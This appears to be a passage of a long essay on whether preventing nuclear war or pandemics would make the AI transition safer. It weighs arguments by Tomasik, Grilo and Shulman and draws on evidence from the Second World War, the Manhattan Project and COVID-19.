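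People who agree to slow down can choose which work to slow. Grace counted it as slowing AI if researchers and money moved from dangerous projects to safer ones, or if developers halted one category of work until they had strong confidence in its safety. Safety research could then continue at the same pace or speed up. By contrast, a nuclear strike on a city with several AI companies would stop all AI work there, including safety tests.

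An agreement can also set a sensible condition for ending the pause, such as approval from outside evaluators. After a war, developers could resume as soon as they had chips and electricity, whether or not anyone had made progress on safety. They might well be less patient than before if they had lost years of revenue or feared another attack.

The effect also depends on who slows down. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay about problems that would remain even if people could align AI, mentions the objection that a partial pause may be worse than no pause. If one country stops and others continue, the lead may pass to somebody less careful. A nuclear war would be a crude partial pause, because it would slow the countries that were hit and leave the rest able to continue. The countries left in the lead might be more careful than those they replaced, but nobody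 would have chosen them for that reason.

Someone who wants an agreed slowdown has a particular reason to fear a war, since rival governments would find it harder to agree on anything afterwards. The delay argument better suits someone who has given up on agreement and thinks AI will almost certainly end in disaster unless something stops it. The commenter on the alignment proposal was close to that view.

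### Other ways a catastrophe might help

Tomasik also considered benefits that did not depend on delay. Hostile groups sometimes cooperate against a common enemy. In the 1954 Robbers Cave study, two hostile factions of campers cooperated when they faced a problem that neither could solve alone. Tomasik wondered whether catastrophic risks could lead states to cooperate in the same way, and whether work on climate change might be practice for the harder task of cooperating on AGI. One of his contacts compared this to vaccination.

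A natural pandemic could unite governments more easily than a nuclear war, because every government has a reason to fight a pandemic, while in a nuclear war the enemy is another state. Survivors of a nuclear war might still build new institutions, as survivors of the Second World War did when they founded the United Nations. But Tomasik generally found "inoculation" arguments of this kind weaker than the opposite argument, that a little harm leads to more of it. His climate example also shows that states may not need to suffer a disaster to learn to cooperate. They could learn by preventing one, which is the purpose of the hotline and wastewater grants.

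Tomasik's remaining suggestions were more speculative. Disruption might make people more aware of how terrible suffering can be, and so more concerned to prevent it. If abundant oil and minerals encourage authoritarian rule, as some political scientists believe, a civilisation that rebuilt with fewer of them might be more democratic. He also mentioned, as a minority opinion worth exploring, that a more authoritarian world could coordinate better and enforce safeguards on AI. The last two ideas require a catastrophe large enough to change the world's political systems, which few pandemics would be.

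### How doubt about the sign reduces the benefit

A funder who is unsure of the sign can use an expected value for s, which is an average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a catastrophe raises AI risk by 5 points with probability 0.6 and lowers it by 5 points with probability 0.4:

expected s = 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point

This is a fifth of the 5 points that the funder would use if the harm were certain, so preventing the catastrophe gives a fifth of the indirect benefit. At even odds the expected value is zero, and the foundation has no AI-related reason to pay for either grant or to refuse it. The effect of other odds, with the same 5 points in each direction, is as follows:

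| Probability that a catastrophe raises AI risk | Expected s, in points | Share of the value without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 90% | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 3 | 60% |
| 70% | 2 | 40% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | −1 | −20% |

The first commenter in the 2011 exchange used the same reasoning to defend nuclear work. If the odds are two to one that a war would increase existential risk rather than reduce it, and the effects are of equal size, preventing war keeps a third of its estimated value. The commenter considered this roughly the same order of magnitude as before, which is fair because the original estimate spanned a factor of ten. Closer to even odds, however, small changes of opinion matter more. Raising the probability that a war would increase risk from 60% to 70% doubles the expected benefit of preventing one, while lowering it from 60% to 40% turns that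 benefit into an expected harm of the same size. For a funder in that range, it may be more useful to investigate whether a war would increase or reduce existential risk than to refine the probability of a war.

The two effects may differ in size. If a catastrophe would either raise AI risk by u points or lower it by v points, the break-even probability of harm is v ÷ (u + v). With a possible harm of 5 points and a possible gain of 10, the expected s is positive only if the funder thinks the probability of harm is above two-thirds.

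A, the AI risk without a catastrophe, limits how large u and v can be. Someone who puts A at 95% can think a catastrophe would raise AI risk by at most 5 points, because no risk can exceed 100%, but can think it would lower the risk by as much as 95. Someone who puts A at 5% has the opposite limits. This helps explain why the people most attracted to the delay argument tend to be very pessimistic about AI. It also means that a pessimist cannot treat a high A as reason enough to expect a large indirect benefit.

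The average can also hide differences between catastrophes. The 2011 user who had broken down the guess pointed out that even if preventing nuclear war reduces existential risk on average, a particular measure might increase it, because the wars it prevents might be unusual. The foundation therefore needs a value of s for the catastrophes that each grant would prevent. The delay argument is strongest for a war that destroys chip production in every leading country for decades. It is much weaker for a pandemic that leaves every data centre standing, and weaker still if two AI powers blame each other for that pandemic. A false alarm on a crisis hotline could lead to a small exchange or an all-out one, so the hotline's value of s has to combine both.

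### Why the answer also depends on values

Two funders can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether preventing a catastrophe is good for the long-term future. Tomasik's change of mind is an example. In 2013 he wrote partly for negative utilitarians, who think that only reducing suffering matters. Some of them fear that humanity, or an AI that replaces it, will settle other planets and create enormous suffering there. For them, a disaster may be bad because it makes AGI development more reckless, but it may also be good because it makes space settlement less likely. At the time, Tomasik found it plausible that the first effect was larger.

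In a note added in July 2015, he wrote that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AGI. His main reason was that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, had a substantial chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of merely causing "mayhem and conflict". In the 2008 survey he had used in the original essay, the median estimates made an engineered pandemic that killed more than a million people only 15 times as likely as one that killed everybody, a far lower ratio than for natural pandemics. When the ratio is lower, a prevention programme does more to protect humanity from extinction and less to protect survivors from disorder.

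This reversal changes what a funder wants to do with the estimate of s, but not s itself. Most people would count protection from extinction as a large added benefit of the wastewater grant, but Tomasik counted it as a harm. He treated extinction caused by AGI differently, because an AGI that wiped out humanity would probably settle space itself. He advised negative utilitarians to choose more clearly beneficial projects, such as research on reducing suffering in the far future.

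### Why nobody should favour a catastrophe

The arguments in favour of delay alarm people because someone persuaded by them might try to cause a catastrophe. One reader of the comment about a "shock" that might save humanity from AI asked why nobody should worry that the commenter would try to cause one. The 2011 commenter who thought a nuclear war might reduce existential risk had anticipated the question, adding that trying to bring one about was probably "not a winning strategy".

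Tomasik gave the fullest answer in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He concluded that even if further research showed that catastrophes improved the long-term future, people should never support them, and should probably still oppose them when doing so took very few resources. He argued that many other people care deeply about preventing disasters in the near term, so working against them would be unwise by any reasonable rule for getting along in society. It was also unlikely to be the best way for anyone to achieve their goals. Somebody who came to believe that s was negative should instead look for ways to improve the prospects for cooperation on AGI that everyone else could support.

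## The case for funding AI work directly and judging other work on its own merits

Tomasik gave similar advice to people who think s is positive. He wrote in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that even if preventing catastrophes makes the AI transition safer, altruists can probably find better projects. A funder can therefore believe in the indirect benefit and still ignore it when deciding what to fund. Direct AI work might lower AI risk more per dollar, or nuclear and pandemic work might save so many lives that its effect on AI wouldn't change the decision.

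### Tomasik's reasons for direct work

Tomasik would have put the money into cooperation on AGI, or into international cooperation and governance in general. Work on AGI addresses the problem directly. In 2013 it also had less funding, because it was a fringe subject with few of the visible results and historical precedents that attract mainstream philanthropists. He thought general cooperation was more clearly beneficial, with fewer unknowns and fewer causal steps between the work and the goal.

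Each added step in the chain makes a grant less likely to reduce AI risk. The hotline lowers AI risk only if it prevents a war, that war would have made AI developers more careless, and those developers could still have built AGI afterward. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, the grant has a one in eight chance of working as intended, compared with one in two for an AI grant that depends on a single such condition.

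Few AI grants are that simple, though. A research project has to produce a method that works, a company has to adopt it, and the method has to keep working on systems more capable than the ones the researchers studied. A contributor to the forum discussion *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* doubted that such a young field had many easy gains to offer, and was unsure whether past efforts on AI risk, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. A funder who discounts the hotline because it might do more harm than good should discount AI research for the same reason.

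Tomasik's preference is also a weaker objection to the hotline than to wastewater testing, because a hotline between two rival governments is itself a form of international cooperation.

### Grilo's comparison of risk and spending

Grilo reached a similar conclusion with numbers. In his post on nuclear risk, he estimated the yearly chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction between 2025 and 2050 by multiplying three probabilities:

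- 1.31% that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war in a given year
- 4.22% that the world then produces too little food
- one in a million that the shortage ends humanity

The product is about 5.5 in ten billion. He took the geometric mean of that and a much lower figure based on deaths in past wars, and got about 6 in a trillion. His guess for AI was one in 100,000 a year, or 1.7 million times as high. He also estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk and $114 million on AI safety, a ratio of 35. Multiplying the two ratios, he estimated that AI carried 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar of existing spending as nuclear war.

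Grilo did not claim that the best AI grants were 60 million times as effective. He expected the indirect effects of nuclear work to narrow the gap greatly, but he thought nuclear projects would have to be impossibly good to close it.

Readers objected to several of Grilo's inputs. He based the one-in-a-million figure on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One reader pointed out that this is an average over good times and bad, while the calculation should use the risk to a species whose food supply has just failed. Grilo replied that humans normally have so much food that only a severe shortage would put them in the position of an ordinary mammal.

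Another reader thought nobody could be so confident about something as poorly understood as nuclear war. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, a funder should assume a risk of at least one in a million, however small the risk looks in the other 90% of cases. Grilo answered that he had drawn on 111 statistical models of past wars. But all 111 could underestimate the risk for the same reason, and his estimate is so low, at a few in a trillion, that even a small chance of this outweighs it.

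A third commenter objected to the spending comparison. Governments and philanthropists can do different things with their money, and philanthropists spent only about $30 million a year on nuclear risk. That is less than the roughly $80 million that philanthropists and the US National Science Foundation were spending on AI safety. Here is how much each objection matters:

| Inputs | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk | Nuclear spending ÷ AI safety spending | Product |
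|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo's own | 1.7 million | 35 | 60 million |
| Nuclear risk raised to one in a million a year | 10 | 35 | 350 |
| Ord's guesses for both risks | 105 | 35 | 3,700 |
| Ord's guesses, with the third commenter's spending figures | 105 | 0.4 | 40 |

AI comes out ahead in every row. But a factor of 40 is small enough for other considerations to matter, including how much of the nuclear danger is indirect and how much the next dollar can achieve in each field.

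### The retreat to vaguer harms

Grilo thought that people defending nuclear work tended to change their argument when it was challenged. They begin with a harm that researchers can study, such as famine after a nuclear war. When further analysis finds that the extinction risk from famine is low, they turn to something nobody can measure, such as how a war would change the values that shape advanced AI. Grilo called this a "regression to the inscrutable".

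The complaint is a fair warning, because if each failed argument is replaced by one that is harder to check, no evidence can ever count against nuclear work. But the order in which people give their reasons is weak evidence of whether the last one is true. The complaint also doesn't apply to everyone. The commenter who appears to be Shulman agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly, and had long argued this. Tomasik set extinction aside in 2013 and started from the indirect effects.

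Grilo's other point is harder to answer. He wrote that if the worry is that a dictatorship will use AI to make its values permanent, influencing how people develop AI is probably a cheaper way to prevent it. He suggested research on permanent totalitarianism, and thought some ways of making China more democratic might help more than preventing a war that would leave China dominant. He also guessed that most of this danger does not involve a major catastrophe.

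Suppose, in the formula, that AI risk without a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe within the window is 5%, and s is 2 points. Preventing every such war would lower AI risk by 5% of 2 points, or 0.1 points. Direct AI work could match that by removing one-hundredth of the original 10%. Direct work helps whether or not there is a war, while the hotline helps AI safety only in the few cases where a war would otherwise have happened. The hotline compares even less well if the window is shorter.

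Grilo also argued that if his figures for nuclear war left out its indirect harm, a count of near-term extinctions left out much of the harm from AI as well. The commenter replied that extinction makes up far more of the total danger from AI than of that from nuclear war. So Grilo's ratio does overstate the gap between the two dangers, and he himself called it a crucial question whether extinction risk was a good guide to the long-term importance of nuclear war.

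They disagreed much less about how to spend the money. The commenter thought a donor's next dollar could usually save more lives, and do more for the future, if spent on other risks. He had favoured giving nuclear work less than 1% of what he would add to AI work, mainly to fund cheap opportunities and find out whether there were more. An exceptionally effective way to prevent nuclear war would be worth funding for the sake of future generations too, but he considered such opportunities "extremely scarce".

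### Suspicious convergence

People who are already committed to a cause tend to find that it also serves whatever goal has just become important. Effective altruists call this suspicious convergence. For example, an opera lover might say that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts, then, when a friend says she cares about human welfare, tell her that it is the best way to support that too.

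The opera lover's claim is suspicious because of the word "best". Two good things often go together, so it would not be surprising if the opera did something for welfare. But when there are hundreds of places to give, the one that ranks first by one measure will rarely rank first by another, even if the two rankings are broadly similar. The same suspicion applies to an arms-control specialist who becomes worried about AI and concludes that arms control is the best thing anyone can do about it, but not to one who says only that arms control also makes the AI transition somewhat safer.

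Even the stronger claim could be true, because a biased person can still be right. A funder can test it by asking whether the new goal has changed anything. Someone who took up nuclear work to reduce AI risk should care especially about wars between the countries that lead in AI, and might drop projects that save many lives elsewhere. Grilo observed that effective altruist funders seemed to have chosen most of their nuclear grants to limit the immediate damage of a war, especially nuclear winter, rather than to prevent permanent totalitarianism. This suggests that AI was not the reason for those grants, though they may still have reduced AI risk.

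When Grilo raised suspicious convergence, the commenter who appears to be Shulman asked what exactly he was objecting to. That commenter would give nuclear work less than 1% of what he gives AI, so he is hardly protecting a favourite cause. Grilo was arguing against his own interest. He worked as a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes resilient foods, but argued that donors worried about extinction should fund AI instead.

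AI safety researchers are open to the same suspicion, because those who conclude that every spare dollar should go to AI safety are ranking their own work as the most important in the world.

### Diminishing returns and the case for a portfolio

The best reply to the argument for direct work is that the most promising AI grants will run out. Suppose that each doubling of yearly spending on AI safety lowers AI risk by 1 percentage point. Lowering the risk by 0.01 points then requires spending about 0.7% more, which is about $700,000 when the field spends $100 million and about $14 million when it spends $2 billion. A nuclear programme that lowers AI risk by the same amount for $10 million is a worse buy than direct work at the first level of spending but a better one at the second. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why direct work may not remain the better buy as the field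 grows.

Grilo expected AI risk to become much less neglected over the next few decades and the value of further grants to fall significantly. His $114 million figure was for 2023 and is a poor guide to 2026. About $32 million of it came from an estimate for safety teams at four companies, and that estimate assumed Anthropic had 164 people, with 10 to 40 of them working on safety. The figure also left out most government activity. The commenter who objected to the spending comparison thought that an AI total compiled as generously as the nuclear one, including the cost of regulators and new legislation, could already be in the billions.

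On Grilo's own numbers, AI work would still beat nuclear work by a factor of about 600,000 if spending on AI safety were a hundred times his figure. With the inputs in the last row of the table, a tenfold increase in that spending would cut AI's lead from a factor of 40 to 4. A funder who finds those inputs more believable needs an up-to-date count of AI safety spending before assuming that AI work is the better use of money.

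Returns may not fall steadily, either. Stronger AI systems give safety researchers new things to study, and one argument Grace collected is that safety work may be most productive shortly before someone builds a dangerous system. If so, a large field could still have excellent uses for money, provided it had enough trained people to spend it well.

A large funder has good reason to support a mix of direct AI work and other projects, because returns diminish and a foundation with hundreds of millions to spend can exhaust the best AI grants by itself. A donor with $10,000 should usually give it all to the best option available, since the mix that matters is the one across all donors. Some money and people can't move between fields. An experienced arms-control negotiator may have little to offer AI research, and a donor may refuse to pay for AI work at all. Grilo accepted that advisers could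 sensibly steer such a donor towards nuclear projects, since the money might otherwise go somewhere worse.

### Shulman's case from the lives of people alive today

Nuclear and pandemic work may be worth funding even without credit for its effect on AI. Shulman argued in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* that preventing disasters passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even for someone who places no value on the distant future. One of his examples was an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Such an impact happens about once in a million centuries, but it would cost more than a year's economic output, so some spending on prevention is worthwhile.

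The same reasoning supports far more spending on larger risks:

1. US government agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one American life.
2. At that price, saving every American is worth about $1,300 trillion.
3. If the risk of human extinction over the next century is one in six, as Ord's figures suggest, the expected loss is about $217 trillion.
4. Reducing that risk by a hundredth of its size, from about 16.7% to 16.5%, is therefore worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States.

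Shulman thought well-chosen projects could achieve this for less than about $2.2 billion, a thousandth of that sum. He attributed governments' failure to spend it to how voters respond to rare disasters. Spending on flood defences rises after a great flood and falls as people forget, although the danger hasn't changed.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, turned this into a proposal for public policy. They were responding to longtermists, who think improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. As a guide for governments, that view would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which no democracy could accept. Cost-benefit analysis also supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes, but it limits how much people today would have to sacrifice.

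Most of the one-in-six figure, however, comes from AI. Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten this century and the risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, removing a hundredth of the AI risk is worth $1.3 trillion to the United States, and removing a hundredth of the nuclear risk is worth $13 billion. Neel Nanda, writing soon after he joined Anthropic, argued that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in his lifetime and a 0.1% chance of a biological one were enough to justify working on both, without appealing to future generations. Concern for people alive today can therefore be a reason to work on AI directly.

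Nuclear and pandemic work looks better when survivable disasters are also counted. The median respondent in the 2008 survey Tomasik used put the chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a billion people at 10%, and the chance of one that kills everybody at 1%. With 8 billion people alive, extinction accounts for 80 million expected deaths. The remaining 9% chance, of a war that kills more than a billion but not everybody, accounts for at least 90 million, before adding any smaller wars. Counting only extinction therefore leaves out more than half of the lives the hotline might save.

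It is still much easier for a project to pass a government's test than to be the best use of a donation. On Shulman's figures, the United States should pay up to $13 trillion to lower extinction risk by one percentage point. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* includes a much stricter threshold of $234 billion for the whole world to spend on the same reduction. With 7.8 billion people alive, that comes to $3,000 for each expected life saved, roughly what the best health charities in poor countries need to save one. A project could be an excellent use of public money and still cost fifty times too much for a donor who would otherwise pay for malaria nets.

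Some nuclear projects might meet even the stricter test. Grilo cited estimates by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which looks for promising new causes. It estimated that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals was 5,250 times as cost-effective as leading health charities, and that a pilot study of a resilient food was 14 times as cost-effective. The centre warned that its headline result would almost certainly fall with further study. Grilo cut the lobbying figure to 1% of the original, which still left lobbying about 50 times as cost-effective as those charities.

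### How the choice of projects would change

A funder who accepts Shulman's case can ignore s and the argument about whether it is positive or negative. The grants will then go where they save the most lives, which may not be where they would most help the AI transition.

After a large nuclear war, famine could kill huge numbers of people in poor countries that took no part in it. Grilo thought that in most such famines, keeping food moving between countries would save more lives per dollar than new ways of growing it. Such a programme could be the best choice for a funder whose goal is to save lives. But Grilo also thought these countries play too small a part in developing advanced technology for their fate to affect the distant future much. The commenter who appears to be Shulman also saw less long-term value in protecting countries outside the war than in preventing the war. A hotline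 between two AI powers might do more for AI safety than a food programme, even while saving fewer lives.

The wastewater group would face a similar choice. To save the most lives, it should test where dangerous outbreaks are most likely to begin and spread. If its main concern were AI, it might spend more on tracing where a pathogen came from, so that the United States and China would be less likely to blame each other for an outbreak that neither had caused.

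The best objection to judging projects on lives alone is that the foundation can miss a cheap way to reduce AI risk. Suppose it has one budget for saving lives and another for AI. For $10 million, a food programme would save 1,000 lives and the hotline would save 900. Judged on lives alone, the foundation would choose the food programme. But it could pay $9 million towards the hotline from the lives budget and still save as many lives per dollar as the food programme would. Only the remaining $1 million would need to come from the AI budget. The foundation should fund the hotline if that $1 million would reduce AI risk more than the best direct AI grant of the same size. If the full $10 million had to be justified by the hotline's effect on AI risk, the hotline would probably lose to direct AI grants.

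## What past wars and COVID-19 suggest

People who disagree about the sign of s disagree partly about the effects of a large shock. The delay argument assumes that a shock slows the relevant technology, while Tomasik's argument assumes that it makes states more hostile to each other and less careful, so that they race and take risks. The Second World War left a detailed record on both points, and COVID-19 is the only global disaster so far to strike after AI became a large industry.

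### Research during the Second World War

The forum writer poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, put World War II's death toll at about 75 million, or 3% of the world's population. The war also led the United States to make one of the largest public investments in applied research in its history, through a wartime agency called the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention the agency funded and found that its money started clusters of technological activity across the country, with more high-tech businesses and more jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because inventors and companies benefit from working near others in the same field.

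A war can speed up technology for decades after the fighting stops. But this finding comes from the United States, whose cities and factories survived almost untouched. It also covers what happened where American money went, and does not subtract the research that the war destroyed or prevented in Europe and Asia.

The race for the atomic bomb allows a comparison of how the same war affected different countries' programmes. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and all five major powers in the war then tried to build a bomb. The table draws on the account of these programmes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

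| Country | The bomb programme during the war | First bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Three years of minor effort, then an enormous one from September 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939; much lower priority after the German invasion of 1941; about 20 scientists in 1943 | 1949 |
| Britain | Early lead in theory, but too little industry to produce the material; scientists joined the American project in 1943 | 1952 |
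| Germany | Early start, then low priority from 1942; Allied sabotage and finally invasion | None |
| Japan | About 100 researchers and a shortage of uranium | None |

Only the United States, whose factories were beyond the enemy's reach, finished an atomic bomb before World War II ended. This result supports both sides of the argument, because fear of an enemy sped up the work in one country while invasion and shortages slowed it in others. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the United States also had the largest economy, and Nazi persecution had weakened German physics before the war began. Half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated.

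The Soviet atomic bomb programme suggests that a destructive war need not delay technology for long. German armies had devastated the western Soviet Union, yet Soviet scientists tested a bomb four years after the war ended. Spies helped them by copying thousands of pages of American and British secrets. According to Ord, this is often estimated to have saved one to two years. The Soviet government also learned from the Hiroshima bombing that a bomb was possible, and it expanded its programme immediately. After a future catastrophe, any state that still had the industry to build AI would likewise know from the start that powerful AI was possible.

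### Speed, secrecy and risk in the Manhattan Project

The American government was slow to pursue the atomic bomb at first, despite the war. President Roosevelt received a letter signed by Albert Einstein warning about atomic bombs in 1939, but for three years the work stayed with a badly run, poorly funded committee. When British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, the head of the committee filed the report away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

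Once the US government committed to the Manhattan Project, it spent about $1.8 billion in three years, compared with $15 million in the three years before. At its peak in 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people and used about 0.4% of US GDP. Its managers paid for several ways of making bomb material at once, so that a failure in one would not delay the others. The uranium and plutonium bombs posed very different technical problems, and American aircraft dropped them three days apart.

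The Manhattan Project cost as much as nine days of American war spending. Congress might have fought over that sum in peacetime, but in 1944 it was a small item in an emergency budget. A war could loosen budgets for AI in the same way, though it would probably have less effect. Governments had spent almost nothing on atomic bombs before the war, whereas private investors put $93.5 billion into AI in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022). That is well over twice the cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. Spending that is already so large can't easily grow a hundredfold in an emergency.

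The record on carelessness is mixed. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to ignite the air or the oceans and destroy all life. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the study, took this seriously and told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Further calculations convinced the group that a runaway reaction was impossible, and the work went on.

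These scientists were willing to consider stopping, even in a race against Hitler, but they had nobody independent to check their answer. Secrecy ruled out outside reviewers, and the scientists had strong reasons to want the bomb to be safe to test. Ord argues that the project could at least have given a second team the same problem, or asked a few scientists to make the best case against going ahead. He doubts that the chance of a serious error was below 1%, because American atomic scientists later made a serious error in a somewhat similar calculation. In 1954 they predicted that a test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

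Castle Bravo shows that such calculations can go badly wrong, but it is weak evidence that war caused the danger. In 1954 the scientists had more time and knew more about the physics than during the war, and they still made the mistake. The war contributed to the danger by making the work secret. A government that took over an AI project after a nuclear war might well keep careful engineers but shut out external testers. The public would then have to trust the developer's own assessment.

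The Americans did not know how far the German programme had got, and worried that Germany might use radioactive material to poison food supplies. By mid-1943, this fear had also led some leading atomic scientists to begin theoretical work on a similar weapon. They dropped it when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try the idea. Germany had given up on a large bomb programme in 1942. Ord thinks some American scientists might have stopped work if they had known. But he also expects that Germany would have expanded its programme if it had learned how much the Americans were doing, so better information would not necessarily have eased the race.

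Winning the race also left little time for caution afterwards. Rivals learned the key ideas between two months and two years after the breakthroughs, despite some of the strictest secrecy in history. Ord concludes that an AI developer cannot count on building powerful systems first and then using its lead to make them safe. If a catastrophe made governments rush AI development, the winner's lead might therefore leave no time for testing.

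All of this is moderate evidence for Tomasik's view. The war brought speed, secrecy and a willingness to decide in private whether to take an extreme risk, but we don't know how the same scientists would have developed the bomb in peacetime.

### The nuclear programmes that followed conflicts

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik supported his argument by listing conflicts that led to nuclear weapons programmes. He attributed the American and German programmes to the Second World War, and those of the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France to the Cold War. He linked India's programme to its conflict with China, Pakistan's to the harsh terms that followed its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel's to conflicts with its neighbours.

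The list supports the claim that rivalry leads states to seek weapons more strongly than the claim that war does. Germany began secret work in April 1939, and the Soviet Union had an official programme that year, two years before Germany invaded it. Scientists had only just discovered fission, so states would probably have started exploring bombs around then even if peace had lasted. The four Cold War entries came out of a long confrontation, and Britain and France built their bombs while allied to the strongest nuclear power.

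Tomasik also chose only states that tried to build a bomb. A proper test would include states that suffered a terrible war and did not try to build one afterwards, such as Germany and Japan. Both were defeated and devastated in 1945 and later rebuilt advanced industries, but neither has built a nuclear weapon. Occupation and then American protection took away much of the need. The effect of a war on rivalry evidently depends on how the war ends and who is left in charge.

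India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, twelve years after its war with China. Pakistan followed in 1998, twenty-seven years after the defeat that Tomasik mentions. Responses to war that are this slow would often come too late to affect the AI transition. States that already have AI companies could react much faster, as the United States did once it decided to build a bomb.

The strongest support for Tomasik comes from what the existing nuclear powers did after the war. poppinfresh points out that states then spread nuclear weapons and invented missile submarines and intercontinental missiles, while the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans did, but it flew the first intercontinental missile in 1957. States nearly used the new weapons by accident several times during the Cold War.

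Even so, poppinfresh was very uncertain whether tension makes the world more dangerous overall. Frightened states also develop defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere at once. Because the effects of tension were too unclear, poppinfresh left it out of the post's numerical model of how war between great powers could lead to an existential catastrophe.

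### The institutions that followed wars

States also founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. The League did not prevent another world war. The United Nations has lasted, but delegates signed its charter three weeks before the first nuclear test, and most of them had never heard of the bomb. A war would support the idea that a catastrophe could make the AI transition safer only if it produced an institution that controlled the dangerous technology itself. Governments came close to trying this after 1945 but did not succeed.

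The physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, so that the Soviets could become partners in controlling it. He persuaded Roosevelt in 1944, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. Ord thinks sharing the information would have risked little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets, but he is unsure whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War.

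In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this period for lessons about governing powerful technologies. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they write that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical". The war and the bomb made people want international control, but the victors distrusted each other too much to agree on it.

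The Cuban missile crisis almost led to nuclear war in 1962, and the following year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. This cooperation was more limited than the post-war institutions, but a near miss was enough to prompt it. Those institutions therefore give only weak support to the hope that a catastrophe would improve control of AI.

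### AI research and investment during COVID-19

AI did not measurably slow down in 2020 or 2021. *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021), an article from Stanford University's AI research and policy institute, HAI, reports that total global investment in AI grew by 40% in 2020, compared with about 12% in 2019. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, about half of companies said the pandemic had not changed their investment in AI, 27% had increased it because of the pandemic, and slightly fewer had cut it. Much of the new money went into drug discovery, where private investment rose to $13.8 billion, 4.5 times the 2019 figure.

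*AI Progress Report* (2022), a summary of Stanford's figures, puts private AI investment at $42.2 billion in 2020 and $93.5 billion in 2021. In 2021 the money went to fewer new companies in larger amounts, with fifteen deals worth at least $500 million, compared with four in 2020.

Hiring was less uniform. Across 14 countries, the rate of AI hiring in 2020 was on average 2.2 times its 2016 level, but American employers advertised about 300,000 AI jobs that year, down from about 325,000 in 2019. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sat on the committee behind Stanford's index, suggested that the American market was more mature. The pandemic may also have contributed to the decline.

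Many scientists lost working time when COVID-19 closed laboratories and schools. AI researchers had an advantage because much of their work needs only a computer and a connection to a data centre. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) describes significant progress in 2020 in recognising images, faces and voices. It also notes that attendance at AI conferences jumped when they moved online, though attendance is a poor measure of research. OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in mid-2020.

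Private investment in AI did fall in 2022. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) puts it at $91.9 billion, 26.7% less than in 2021. (That implies about $125 billion in 2021, so Stanford had evidently revised its earlier figure upwards.) Ray Perrault, a co-director of the index committee, told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that investment in start-ups of every kind had dropped that year, and that his team had not established whether AI start-ups did better or worse than others. A general fall in start-up investment in the third year of the pandemic is weak evidence that the pandemic itself slowed AI.

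Chips were the most likely bottleneck. A worldwide shortage forced car makers to stop production lines, and it may have delayed some AI projects too. Investment figures can't show whether it did, since a company can raise money in a year when it can't get hardware. But AI still progressed rapidly despite any delay.

These numbers make it more plausible that AI companies could keep working while a pandemic occupied governments, but they don't measure how carefully the companies tested their systems.

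### The United States and China during the pandemic

Relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, worsened during the pandemic. COVID-19 probably added to the hostility, but much of it would have existed anyway. Officials from each country publicly blamed the other for the virus, but the trade war had already begun in 2018, and American restrictions on the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the United States also restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, because of concerns about China's military rather than the pandemic.

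Researchers in the two countries went on working together. Teams with members in both published more than 9,000 AI papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, and no other pair of countries produced more joint papers over that period. However, the comparison with 2010 doesn't show what changed between 2019 and 2021, and some of these papers must have come from projects that began before the pandemic. Scientists who write papers together also have little say over whether their governments sign a treaty. COVID-19 therefore gives slight support to the view that a pandemic makes states more hostile.

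### How far the comparisons carry

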